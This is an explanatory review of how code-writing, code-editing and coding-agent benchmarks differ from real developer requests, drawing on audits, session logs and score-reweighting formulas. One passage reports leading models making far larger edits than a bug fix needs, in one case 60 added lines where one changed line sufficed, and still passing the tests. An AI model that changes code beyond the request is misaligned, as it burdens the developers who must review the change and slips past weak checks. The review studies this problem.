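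The coursework result also suggests that many of the low scores reflect missing information. If an assignment doesn't specify which data to include, a system can draw a sensible chart and still lose points because it differs from the one in the notebook. A real user could reply with a correction, but VisCodeBench allows only one request per chart. ChartDialogs is closer to real use in this respect, despite its random goals, because its conversations average 4.8 messages.

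## Do code-editing benchmarks test the edits developers make?

Researchers compared code-writing benchmarks with real code before they studied code-editing benchmarks. They began with tests such as HumanEval, in which a model writes a function (a named block of code that does one job) from a description. HumanEval's functions need only what comes with Python, whereas most real functions depend on other code.

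Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CoderEval*, analyzed the 100 most popular Java projects and the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub. More than 70% of the functions relied on other code in the project or on libraries that programmers have to install. The researchers then built a benchmark of 460 functions from real projects. ChatGPT's first attempt was right for 36% of the standalone Python functions but only 15% of the others. Part of that gap arose because the test didn't show the model the surrounding code, which a programmer would have open.

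In *DevEval*, a later benchmark, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 wrote 17% of functions correctly from a description alone and 53% when it could also see the rest of the file. They also examined over a million functions in 500 Python repositories and found that 73% depended on code in the same repository. Their definition of dependence is stricter than CoderEval's because it excludes installed libraries, so the two studies agree less closely than their percentages suggest.

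Much the same group used these figures again for a newer benchmark. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *EvoCodeBench*, give this comparison:

| Source | Functions that depend on their repository | Dependencies per function |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0% | 0 |
| CoderEval | 64% | 1.73 |
| DevEval | 73% | 3.41 |
| EvoCodeBench | 73% | 3.46 |
| 500 real repositories | 73% | 3.22 |

DevEval and EvoCodeBench match the repositories because their makers chose functions that would match. But a match on one property doesn't guarantee a match on others. Of EvoCodeBench's 275 functions, 120 are for science and engineering and only one is for security. Both benchmarks also include only functions with working tests, which 3,764 of DevEval's 590,365 candidates (about 0.6%) had.

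### Two benchmarks out of 180

Developers also use AI to change existing code. In instructed code editing, a developer selects some code and types a request such as "fix this", and the model rewrites it. In *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025) counted 291 software-engineering benchmarks released before June 2025, but very few test this skill.

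In April 2026, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur reported searching about 180 catalogued code benchmarks for ones in which people wrote the editing instructions and automated tests judged the results. They found only two, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, and audited both.

Eight experienced Python programmers wrote CanItEdit's 105 problems by hand (Cassano, Li and colleagues, *Can It Edit?*, 2023). They aimed for 35 problems each on fixing errors, improving existing features and meeting new requirements. EDIT-Bench's 108 core problems began as real requests (Chi, Chen and colleagues, *EDIT-BENCH*, 2025). Translating them into other languages, such as Russian and Chinese, brought the total to 540 without adding any new edits.

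Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur compared the benchmarks with field data from three sources. They used GitHub's Octoverse report for programming languages, human pull requests from AIDev for the intent of edits, and Copilot Arena for the kind of software.

| | Real use | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language | TypeScript is the most used | Over 90% Python, no TypeScript | Over 90% Python, no TypeScript |
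| Documentation, maintenance, build and automation edits | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Algorithms | 18% | 68.6% | – |
| AI and machine learning | 7% | – | 36.1% |
| Websites' and apps' interfaces (frontend) and server code (backend) | 46% | 0% | 24.1% |

New features and bug fixes make up 79% to 86% of each benchmark's problems. The audit's abstract lists testing among the missing kinds of edit, but its detailed results include two test-related problems in each benchmark.

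Matching Copilot Arena's mix of software would require replacing at least half of CanItEdit's problems, and matching the intents in AIDev would require replacing at least 31% of EDIT-Bench's.

### Are these the right comparisons?

None of the three sources records instructed edits. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur acknowledge this and call them the best available proxies.

EDIT-Bench's own raw data provide a better comparison for languages. Chi and colleagues report that 43% of the code users wanted edited was in Python, 21% in JavaScript or TypeScript, 18% in PHP and 7% in HTML. Python was the most common language among these users, but its share of the benchmark is about twice its share of the raw data. PHP, a language for websites, is missing from both benchmarks despite its 18% share.

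The comparison of intents is the least reliable. A pull request that updates a project's libraries is ordinary work, but a developer might do it by hand or leave it to an agent instead of selecting code and typing an instruction. The right share for an editing benchmark may therefore be lower than 31.4%, but it is almost certainly above zero. If these four kinds made up even 5% of instructed edits, a random sample of 108 would have a 0.4% chance of including none of them.

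The figure for machine learning also depends on the source. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,831 pieces of AI-written code that developers had accepted and then changed by hand. About 15% were for machine learning, which would make EDIT-Bench's share a little over twice the real one instead of five times. But the data cover only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the developers weren't instructing a model to make the edits.

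A language model assigned the audit's labels, and different labels can change the size of a gap. The model put 68.6% of CanItEdit's problems under algorithms, whereas Cassano and colleagues list 39 of the 105 (37%) under data structures and algorithms. They list another 25 under mathematics, which isn't one of the audit's seven categories, so the model probably counted most of those as algorithms too. The 68.6% figure is the better one to compare with Copilot Arena's 18%, because the audit used categories that match Copilot Arena's. But even 37% would be about double Copilot Arena's share.

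Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur also overstate the evidence for the importance of editing. They write that editing accounts for roughly 19% of real interactions with coding assistants. The number comes from Cassano and colleagues, who found editing requests in 831 of 4,188 chatbot conversations that contained code. Those conversations date from 2023 or earlier and didn't take place in a code editor.

### How EDIT-Bench drifted from its source

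CanItEdit's makers chose its mix of problems. EDIT-Bench's mix is more surprising because its problems come from developers' own work. Chi and colleagues started with 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted, and turned about 4% of them into benchmark problems.

They first limited the benchmark to Python and JavaScript, which excluded PHP at once. They then removed near-duplicates and edits they considered trivial or purely stylistic, such as adding a comment. About 470 candidates remained, and they managed to write tests for fewer than a quarter of those. The counts for each language show where the balance shifted:

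| Stage | Python | JavaScript | Python's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files at the start | 999 | 234 | 81% |
| Files kept as interesting and challenging | 370 | 100 | 79% |
| Problems with working tests | 104 | 9 | 92% |

(The last row totals slightly more than the 108 problems in the finished benchmark.) Choosing the interesting files barely changed the mix of languages, but writing tests changed it a lot, because 28% of the Python candidates made it through that step and only 9% of the JavaScript ones did. Chi and colleagues mention that JavaScript is especially complicated to set up for testing.

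The removal of trivial edits helps explain why the audit found no documentation tasks. The audit counts a request to add a comment as documentation, so the benchmark's makers had deliberately removed part of that category. This was sensible, since easy problems do little to separate good models from bad ones, but it means the score measures how models handle difficult requests rather than typical ones.

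Documentation edits would have been hard to keep in the benchmark anyway, because a program can run a function and check the answer but can't easily check whether a comment is clear. Even for ordinary edits, Chi and colleagues couldn't get a coding agent to write usable tests. When they tried a fully automatic process, every model scored 0%, which meant that the tests were broken or far too strict. Five programmers had to write the tests by hand, which kept the benchmark small.

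With only 108 problems, one person's project can shift the mix of categories. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found that 31 of the problems share their code with at least one other problem. Eleven of them start from the same program for loading Flickr8K, a set of captioned photographs, and differ only in the libraries it imports. If all 11 count as machine learning, keeping just one would lower that category's share from 36% to about 30%. Repetition would then explain some of the excess, but not most of it. In CanItEdit, only six problems share code with another.

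*DevBench* (2026) presents a code-completion benchmark with artificial tasks in six languages, including TypeScript. Its designers studied how developers use completion tools and generated tasks to match. This lets them choose the mix of tasks instead of accepting whatever remains after filtering, but it leaves out real requests.

EDIT-Bench's main advantage over CanItEdit is its requests. One user typed "do not use R style, use python style", and others pasted in an error message with no explanation. Even the brief versions of CanItEdit's instructions are usually complete sentences that name the function to change. EDIT-Bench's code is also about four times as long as CanItEdit's on average. Despite its skewed mix, EDIT-Bench is the better test of whether a model can handle vague requests in a long file.

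### Changes that the tests don't notice

The second half of the audit examines the test suites, the sets of tests used to grade a model's solution to each problem. A suite should check that the model made the requested change and didn't break anything else. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur counted the tests and measured their coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. Tests usually miss mistakes in lines that never run.

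| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per problem (median) | 13 | 4 |
| Coverage of the whole file (median) | 100% | 40% |
| Coverage of the changed lines (median) | – | 85.7% |

CanItEdit does well on test coverage because its creators required full coverage. They also required the tests to fail on the original code and pass on the corrected code. In EDIT-Bench, 14 problems have only one test. The benchmark has no reference solutions, so Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur measured coverage using AI-generated solutions that passed the tests. They could do this for 91 problems, and in 39 of those, the tests ran less than 75% of the changed lines.

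Low coverage was not a fault in 35 of the 39 cases, because the tests were designed to work in another way, for instance by reading the code instead of running it. The other four suites were inadequate. One was supposed to run the edited function on sample data, but its author gave two tests the same name, so the second replaced the first and the function never ran.

Unwanted changes are a bigger concern. Of the 39 low-coverage suites, 23 (about 59%) wouldn't detect changes to code that the model should have left alone. Those 23 account for a quarter of all the problems that Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur could measure. One problem asks the model to add dropout, a technique for training neural networks, and the tests count the dropout layers. A model could add the right number, change the size of the network's other layers and still pass. EDIT-Bench instructs models to change only the selected code,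 but these tests don't check whether they do.

Models can change far more code than a bug fix needs and still pass the tests. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair, and asked leading models to fix them. In one case where changing a single line was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed all five tests. People reviewed 100 of the largest repairs that had passed and judged the extra changes unnecessary in 82% of the cases they could decide.

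When Zhu and colleagues asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, average excess editing fell by about a third and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. EDIT-Bench gives a similar instruction, which may therefore reduce excess editing, but its tests don't measure the reduction. The extra code can be harmless, or even useful, but somebody has to read it before accepting the edit, so a one-line fix and a 60-line rewrite aren't equally good for a developer, even though both get full marks.

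### Problems that no model could solve

Chi and colleagues tested 40 models, and 15 of the problems defeated all of them. Such problems might look like the limit of what AI could do at the time. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur compared the answers of the 12 best models with the instructions and tests, and concluded that 11 of the 15 failures were the benchmark's fault. These are some of the faults:

- A test expects a program to accept that 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² equals 5. The sum is 7, and seven models lost the point for being right.
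- The test environment lacks a file that the program needs, so every solution fails.
- A test looks for one exact phrase in the code and rejects a standard way of doing the same thing.
- An instruction in Chinese uses a word that can mean either "function" or "feature". All 12 models added a feature, but the tests look for a new function.

The other four failures do seem to reflect the models' limits. One problem requires making a program asynchronous, so that it can do other work while it waits for a reply from the internet. Ten of the 12 models added the right keywords but kept a command that makes the program wait. In another, five of the 12 deleted an existing function when the user had only asked for a new one, and this time the tests detected the deletion.

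Only one researcher classified these failures, and a few of the classifications are debatable. For example, the developer who wrote the Chinese request may well have wanted a function. But the wrong sum and the missing file are clear errors. If all 11 problems are impossible to pass, the maximum score on EDIT-Bench is about 90%. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the 40 models, scored 64.8%, which would rise to 72% without those problems. The ranking wouldn't change, because every model failed all 11.

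## Do records of what people ask AI for show the same gap?

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur had to use published pull requests to estimate what developers ask AI for. Session logs, which record people's conversations with AI systems, contain the requests themselves. Researchers who compared such logs with coding-agent benchmarks found a gap in the same direction as the one in public code. The benchmarks consist mostly of bug fixes and new features, while people ask for many other things. Some of those requests never produce code, so they can't be found in public code.

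Logs also preserve the wording and order of requests. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes one developer who reported a symptom and left the AI assistant to find the cause, "table doesn't update until I refresh", and another who was replying to a failed attempt, "Nope, still gray."

### How a GitHub issue becomes a benchmark task

Many coding-agent benchmarks use the method that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests and kept only the pull requests where at least one test failed without the rest of the change and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests. In each task, the AI gets the issue's text and the project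 as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that passes the tests.

These steps all favor work that ends in tested code. If a newcomer asks how a project handles passwords, the question can't become a task, because answering it doesn't involve a pull request.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to SWE-bench from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, 18 of which are private and belong to startups. It leaves out edits of up to 10 lines. The average solution changes 107 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for SWE-bench.

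People also rewrote the task descriptions and added detailed requirements, including the names of any functions that the tests use. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can be underspecified, but they deliberately removed ambiguity. Tests written in advance can't fairly grade answers to a vague request, because they might reject a sensible interpretation of it.

### 14,000 messages from JetBrains users

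Slinko and colleagues, whose method for scoring whole conversations used JetBrains data, studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent in the company's editors. They used a language model to sort both the roughly 14,000 user messages and SWE-Bench Pro's tasks by intent.

New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks (54.7% and 39.1%) but 44.8% of the JetBrains messages (18.9% and 25.9%). Matching the JetBrains shares would require replacing at least 49 of every 100 benchmark tasks. The 44.8% seems to cover sessions of every length. For sessions with at least three messages, the researchers say only that the two categories account for "well under half" of the total.

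In those longer sessions, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1% asked for an explanation of the project's own code. Developers also asked the agent to plan changes, review code, reorganize it and run commands.

The requests were also short. The first message of a session averaged 31 words and later ones 16 to 19, whereas issues in SWE-bench average 195. However, half the sessions had only one message, so giving an agent a single request isn't unrealistic in itself.

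### Three public collections

JetBrains users may not be typical, so Slinko and colleagues also examined three collections of sessions that developers had made public.

The largest of these datasets is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains almost 18,000 agent sessions with more than 229,000 prompts from over 700 repositories. The developers had installed a tool from the company Entire that saves agent sessions alongside the code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

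The second collection comes from SpecStory, a tool that exports a developer's AI chats into the project's folder. Tang and colleagues studied 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to the assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

The third comes from DataClaw, a program that uploads a user's Claude Code and Codex conversations to the data-sharing site Hugging Face. In *DataClaw*, the program's maker, peteromallet, calls it "a performance art project" and a protest against AI companies' data policies.

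The JetBrains team took 1,000 sessions from each collection and sorted the messages with the same model and instructions as before:

| Source | Sessions with three or more messages | Most noticeable feature of those sessions |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | 33% | Bug fixes and new features lead |
| SpecStory | 52% | Similar to JetBrains, with more planning |
| DataClaw | 59% | Running commands, often with short instructions |
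| SWE-chat | 70% | Running commands and planning |

Slinko and colleagues don't give exact shares for the public collections, but one of their experiments suggests that the same benchmark can be much closer to one group of users than to another. After they split SWE-Bench Pro's tasks into several messages, the mix of intents differed from that of the JetBrains sessions by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.26 bits. In a test on 64 of the tasks, the divergence from SWE-chat was 0.47 bits.

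Two of the collections come with their own counts, which use different categories. In SWE-chat, users asked about existing code or behavior in 18.2% of prompts, the most common specific intent. Another 12.6% concerned Git, the program that records versions of code, and 12.1% were requests for new code. A further 31.5% were labeled "other", partly because the model classified each prompt without the surrounding conversation.

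In the SpecStory chats, developers tried to understand the project in 8.2% of messages. They asked for something new in only 5.9% and for changes to existing or unfinished code in 24.8%. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers specify what they want gradually instead of describing the whole task at the start.

Requests for explanation range from 6.1% at JetBrains to 18.2% in SWE-chat, partly because the categories differ. SWE-chat has no separate category for general programming questions, so many of them probably fall under questions about understanding. At JetBrains, explanations and general questions together total 15.8%.

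The logs also contain many corrections from users. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code interrupted it or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro give the agent one request per task, so they can't test how well it responds to a correction.

### Messages and tasks are different units

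The JetBrains comparison is between a share of tasks and a share of messages, which could exaggerate the gap. Suppose a developer sends four messages that ask for a new feature, ask how a function works, report an error in the new code and request a review. Feature requests make up a quarter of the messages, even though the whole session was about one feature.

Splitting the benchmark's tasks had a similar effect. Each task still required the same work, but Slinko and colleagues found several intents that had been implicit in the original text. Comparing each benchmark task with the main goal of a session would be fairer, but they don't report those goals.

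The choice of unit probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the test on 64 tasks, splitting barely changed the similarity to SWE-chat's mix of intents (0.526 with splitting, 0.529 without). Some developers only want an explanation, and no SWE-Bench Pro task covers that goal, whichever unit researchers count.

### How far other benchmarks are from OpenClaw sessions

Lv and colleagues compared several agent benchmarks with 76,155 sessions of OpenClaw, the agent whose sessions they used to build RealClawBench. They then repeated the comparison with 11,638 later sessions, from which they had taken no RealClawBench tasks. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits, and its last column gives the total variation distance for the earlier sessions.

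| Benchmark | Kind of task | Earlier sessions | Later sessions | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | Requests to OpenClaw | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.271 |
| WildClawBench | Tasks written for OpenClaw | 0.283 | 0.336 | 0.370 |
| WorkArena | Office work on websites | 0.607 | 0.710 | 0.798 |
| SWE-bench | GitHub issues | 0.615 | 0.640 | 0.804 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Hard command-line tasks | 0.905 | 0.922 | 0.971 |
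| WebArena | Tasks on websites | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

RealClawBench was bound to match the earlier sessions closely because its tasks came from them. It is also the closest benchmark to the later sessions, so the match isn't limited to the sessions it was built from. But employees of the same organization produced both sets, so the later result doesn't show how well RealClawBench matches OpenClaw use elsewhere.

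WebArena scored 1.000 because its tasks and the OpenClaw sessions had no categories in common. This does not show that the tasks are unrealistic, since a benchmark of online purchases would also score 1.000 if nobody used OpenClaw for shopping.

The other distances also depend heavily on the categories. If all of a benchmark's tasks fall into one category, its total variation distance is 1 minus that category's share of real use. For SWE-bench, a distance of 0.804 would mean that the category holds 19.6% of OpenClaw sessions. Putting 19.6% into the formula for Jensen-Shannon divergence gives 0.615, which matches the published value. The values also match for the later sessions, and for Terminal-Bench 2.0 if its category holds 2.9% of sessions.

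Lv and colleagues therefore almost certainly placed all of SWE-bench in a single category. Their result means that about a fifth of OpenClaw sessions involved the kind of work SWE-bench tests, but it doesn't show whether SWE-bench has a realistic mix of tasks within that kind of work. Likewise, Terminal-Bench 2.0 is so far from OpenClaw use because the comparison treats its tasks as one kind of work, which few OpenClaw sessions involve.

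Questions make up a large share of RealClawBench, as they do in the other logs. Its largest group of tasks (31.3%) involves finding things out from data or code, such as how a program behaves or where a function is. Only 16 of the 281 tasks (5.7%) involve fixing bugs that stop a program from running or compiling properly, though the broader group for changing existing code makes up 22.4%.

Lv and colleagues also use the wording of tasks as evidence of realism. They report that 91.8% of RealClawBench's instructions contain an explicit constraint, such as a file format or a location, compared with 42.3% of SWE-bench's. But they rewrote the users' messages so that each could stand alone, which may have added many of those details, and they do not give the percentage for the original messages. Including constraints more often could even make the instructions less realistic, if OpenClaw users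 write messages as short as those of JetBrains users.

### Meta's benchmark of real prompts

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta turns its developers' conversations with one of its coding assistants into benchmark tasks, keeping the developers' exact words.

REAP, the automated process, starts with conversations that led to a code change that Meta approved and merged. It drops any change that drew on more than one conversation, so that each prompt belongs to one result. It also drops automatic messages, requests that tests can't check, and prompts that mention the finished change. It then undoes the change in the current version of Meta's code and looks for tests that now fail. A language model first removes tests unrelated to the change, then REAP runs each remaining test three times and keeps it only if the third run fails, because early runs often fail for technical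 reasons unrelated to the code.

The resulting benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks selected from tens of thousands of code changes. Hack, a programming language developed at Meta, is the most common, followed by Python, C++ and Kotlin. It's unclear whether Hack accounts for more than half of the tasks, since the paper describes its share as both a "majority" and a "plurality". Refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and feature requests are the most common types of task. Bug fixes are less common, and no type makes up more than a quarter of the benchmark.

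Jha and colleagues read all 132 prompts and identified four features that they consider more common there than in GitHub issues:

- Developers use internal names and abbreviations without explaining them.
- They describe something that a recent change broke and ask the agent to find the cause.
- They point to an existing example and ask the agent to follow the same pattern elsewhere.
- They ask for actions in their working environment, such as carrying out a saved plan or choosing a reviewer.

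Most of the prompts have at least one of these features. The contrast with GitHub is less certain, because the researchers didn't count the same features in a sample of issues. People often report recent breakages on GitHub too. The difference in audience better explains the other three features, because an issue usually has to make sense to strangers, while a developer can expect the assistant to look up a file or an internal name.

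Harvest's mix of tasks differs from the requests that Meta's assistant receives because its process excludes explanations, documentation, changes that affect only a program's appearance, and conversations with more than one user message. It also loses unclear requests and attempts that never led to a merged change. Jha and colleagues accept that the remaining tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than ordinary requests. The five AI models' solve rates, which ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%, therefore apply only to the testable part of those requests. EDIT-Bench also lost some kinds of work because its makers kept only edits for which they could write tests.

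### Where logs and public code agree

Logs and public code both suggest that coding benchmarks contain too many bug fixes and new features. CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench had no documentation, maintenance, build or automation tasks, but pull requests couldn't show whether developers delegate such work to AI. The logs show that they delegate at least some of it. In the SpecStory study, 6.9% of the messages asked for documents, and 10.5% asked the assistant to run commands or use other development tools. Some of those documents were plans and progress notes for the AI to use later, so the figures aren't directly comparable with shares of pull requests.

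Both kinds of evidence also show that benchmarks rely too much on Python. SWE-bench uses only Python, whereas TypeScript is the most used language on GitHub and the main language in 25.8% of the SpecStory repositories, compared with 22.0% for Python. But an organization can have its own mix of languages, as Meta does with Hack.

Explanations, general questions, planning and corrections appear almost exclusively in logs. In 25% of SWE-chat sessions, people wrote all the code they committed, and the agent helped in other ways, such as explaining code or investigating errors. Anyone who saw only the committed code would conclude that AI had played no part.

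Logs of AI use omit work that people do without AI. Developers may avoid asking for something because they expect the agent to fail, then ask for it a few months later when a better model comes out. In SWE-chat, the agent wrote practically all the committed code in under 20% of sessions in February 2026 and over 50% in recent months, so a benchmark that copied February's requests would already be out of date.

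### Whose sessions are in the logs?

Each company study covers a narrow group: people who use JetBrains editors, employees of one organization that runs OpenClaw, or developers who use one assistant at Meta. Outsiders also can't check most of the data. Slinko and colleagues released their modified benchmark tasks but published only totals for the JetBrains sessions. Meta can't release Harvest because it contains the company's own code. Lv and colleagues released their 281 finished tasks but kept the original sessions private.

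All three teams also have something to promote. The JetBrains researchers propose a method for making benchmarks more like session logs, and the other two teams built benchmarks from such logs. Their measurements may well be right, but the teams chose the categories, filters and comparisons themselves. The clearest example is the OpenClaw table, where the team's own benchmark comes first under categories designed around the product that supplied its tasks.

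The university studies are a useful check because they use sessions that developers had already made public. Requests for new code are also a minority in these studies, at 12.1% of prompts in SWE-chat and 5.9% of messages in the SpecStory study. But people who publish their AI conversations are unusual too. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company that makes the logging tool. In the SpecStory study, 67.3% of the repositories have only one contributor, so work in large teams is probably underrepresented. DataClaw users choose which projects to leave out.

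SWE-chat also misses failures. Entire's tool publishes a session only when the developer commits code, so an abandoned session may never appear. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each counted as a complete failure, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100. The missing sessions could also distort the task mix, because people are most likely to abandon the requests that agents handle worst.

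## What does a mismatched task mix do to a score, and can it be corrected?

A benchmark score is an average of pass rates, weighted by the task mix:

score = Σ qᵢrᵢ

where qᵢ is the share of the benchmark that consists of tasks of kind i, and rᵢ is the fraction of those tasks that the system passes. Replacing each qᵢ with pᵢ, the share in real use, gives the score that the system would get with a realistic mix.

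In the invented chart mix, line charts, scatter plots and bar charts make up 50%, 25% and 25% of public code but 10%, 10% and 80% of the benchmark. Suppose that two systems have these pass rates:

| | Line | Scatter | Bar | Score with the benchmark's mix | Score with the field mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 70% | 95% | 89% | 71.25% |
| System B | 85% | 80% | 80% | 80.5% | 82.5% |

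System A wins on the benchmark by 8.5 points, but system B would win by about 11 points on the charts that people make.

### When a mismatch is harmless

Subtracting the field score from the benchmark score gives the error that the mismatch causes:

error = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) rᵢ

Each set of shares adds up to 1, so the differences qᵢ − pᵢ add up to zero. Subtracting the same number from every pass rate therefore leaves the sum unchanged. If that number is r̄, the plain average of the pass rates, the formula becomes

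error = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)(rᵢ − r̄)

System A's average pass rate is 75%, so its error is

(−0.40 × −15) + (−0.15 × −5) + (0.55 × 20) = 17.75 points

The error is zero if the system does equally well on every kind of task, because every rᵢ − r̄ is then zero. System B comes close to this, and its error is only −2 points. The error is also zero if the pass rates are uncorrelated with the mistakes in the shares. For example, a system that passed 90% of line charts, 53% of scatter plots and 80% of bar charts would score about 78% with either mix. The benchmark has too few of the charts this system does best on and too few of those it does worst on, and the two effects cancel out.

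The error is at most the total variation distance multiplied by the gap between the system's highest and lowest pass rates. That limit is 0.55 × 35 = 19.25 points for system A and 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 points for system B, so the distance alone isn't enough to tell how misleading a score is.

Whether the task mix can change a ranking depends on the gap between the two systems in each category. If one system is ahead in every category, no mix can reverse the order. System A is 25 points behind on line charts and 10 behind on scatter plots, but 15 ahead on bar charts. If line charts are always twice as common as scatter plots, system A ranks first only when bar charts make up more than about 57% of the total.

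Benchmarks differ in how much task weights affect the ranking. *GENEB* (2026) compares 40 AI models of DNA on 13 categories of task, some with many more tasks than others. Its ranking barely changes when each category, rather than each task, gets equal weight (rank correlation 0.988). The forecasting benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) also ranks models almost identically under three weightings. By contrast, *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) tests methods for finding the right set of instructions for an AI agent, and one method leads when a certain type of query gets no weight, while another leads when that type gets half the weight or more.

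Lv and colleagues built RealClawBench from OpenClaw sessions. No model's average changes by more than 3 points whether equal weight goes to each task, each of the five task types or each of the 31 subtypes. But Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.8 points, so a small change in the task mix could erase its lead. GPT-5.5 is better at creating files (70.2% to 66.1%), while Opus 4.7 is better at finding things out from data or code (68.6% to 64.4%). Shifting 10% of the benchmark's total weight from finding things out to creating files would produce a tie. With 281 tasks, a 0.8-point lead could also be due to chance.

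The researchers in these cases chose the alternative weights themselves instead of measuring them from real use, so a real task mix could still cause a larger change.

### Reweighting the results

If a benchmark's makers publish each system's pass rate by category, anyone can correct the mix without running a new test. Lv and colleagues define a score for this purpose:

S = Σ p̂(c) × passed(c) / tasks(c)

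where p̂(c) is the estimated share of real sessions in category c, and the fraction is the system's pass rate on the benchmark tasks in that category. They rank models by the plain average, however, and don't publish the reweighted scores. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic theory of uneven AI performance, proposes the same correction with weights from usage logs. Pollsters do something similar when their sample has too many older people.

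*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for such a score to be valid. Every category that occurs in real use must also occur in the benchmark, and within each category, a system's results must follow the same distribution on the benchmark as in real use.

The code-editing benchmarks CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench fail the first condition, because they leave out kinds of edit that make up 31.4% of the human pull requests in Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur's comparison. Reweighting can't correct for this, because there are no tasks of those kinds to weight. If a model solves 65% of edits of the kinds a benchmark covers, its success rate over the whole mix could be anywhere from 45% (0.686 × 65%), if it solves none of the missing kinds, to 76% (44.6% + 31.4%), if it solves all of them.

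Categories with only a few tasks give noisy results. Suppose the chart benchmark has 100 tasks, so only 10 of them are line charts. If system A passed one more of those, its benchmark score would rise by 1 point but its reweighted score would rise by 5. The standard error of a reweighted score is

√ Σ pᵢ² rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of benchmark tasks of kind i. For system A this is 8.6 points, twice the 4.3 points that a benchmark of 100 tasks would have if its mix matched real use. With an error that large, system B's lead of 11 points after reweighting could be luck.

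A realistic task mix may include too few items from rare categories to measure performance on them precisely. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives an example in which 2% of the items that an automatic grader checks are defects. A typical sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects and 40 non-defects, one miss changes the rate by 2.5 points. But half of that sample is defects, so the results need to be reweighted to match the 2% rate before calculating an overall score.

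### Tasks with the same label can still differ

The second condition is harder to check, because it concerns differences that the category labels don't capture. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, looked for such differences in 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks. They measured three properties of each task's reference solution:

- Spread is how widely the change extends across the project's files and folders.
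- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines.
- Centrality combines how closely the changed code is connected to the rest of the project, how often it has changed recently and how complex it is.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite are both mostly bug fixes, yet they differed on all three. FeatBench and FeatureBench are both mostly new features, but FeatBench includes only changes to existing functions, while each FeatureBench task involves replacing at least 100 deleted lines.

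Shayanfar and colleagues ran six combinations of model and agent software on all the tasks, and the tasks they solved tended to have lower spread and centrality. A company whose bugs usually affect many files should therefore expect a lower success rate than a benchmark of one-file bug fixes suggests, even after reweighting.

Finer categories, such as "bug fixes in one file", would make the second condition more plausible, but each would contain fewer tasks. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) avoids categories by weighting each existing task by how typical its prompt is of a new code benchmark. This might also work for real requests, but a prompt such as "fix this" contains almost no information about how hard the job is.

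Another option is to group tasks by difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) does this to correct a rewritten benchmark that may have lost too many of its hard questions. The paper measures difficulty by the average performance of several models on each original question. Real requests rarely have such results, because someone would first have to turn them into tasks with a scoring rule.

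### Rebuilding from field data

Lv and colleagues took on that work for RealClawBench. These are the stages between the OpenClaw logs and the finished benchmark:

| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Calls to AI models in the logs | 450,766 |
| Separate sessions | 110,170 |
| Sessions in which the agent had tools | 76,155 |
| Sessions left after removing automatic messages | 40,713 |
| Clear and safe requests, without duplicates | 6,995 |
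| Requests whose results a program could check | 5,260 |
| Draft tasks | 414 |
| Finished tasks | 281 |

For each task, the researchers reconstructed the files the agent had worked with, rewrote the request to make sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. They then ran AI models on the drafts to find faults such as missing information or checks that accepted wrong answers.

The researchers set the mix of tasks from the 40,713 cleaned sessions, before filtering for quality. Some kinds of request are more likely than others to pass the filters, so sampling only from the 5,260 sessions that passed would have copied that bias into the benchmark. They kept common types at roughly their real share and guaranteed rare types a minimum. A session could still fail a later check, so they also measured how far the mix had drifted at each stage.

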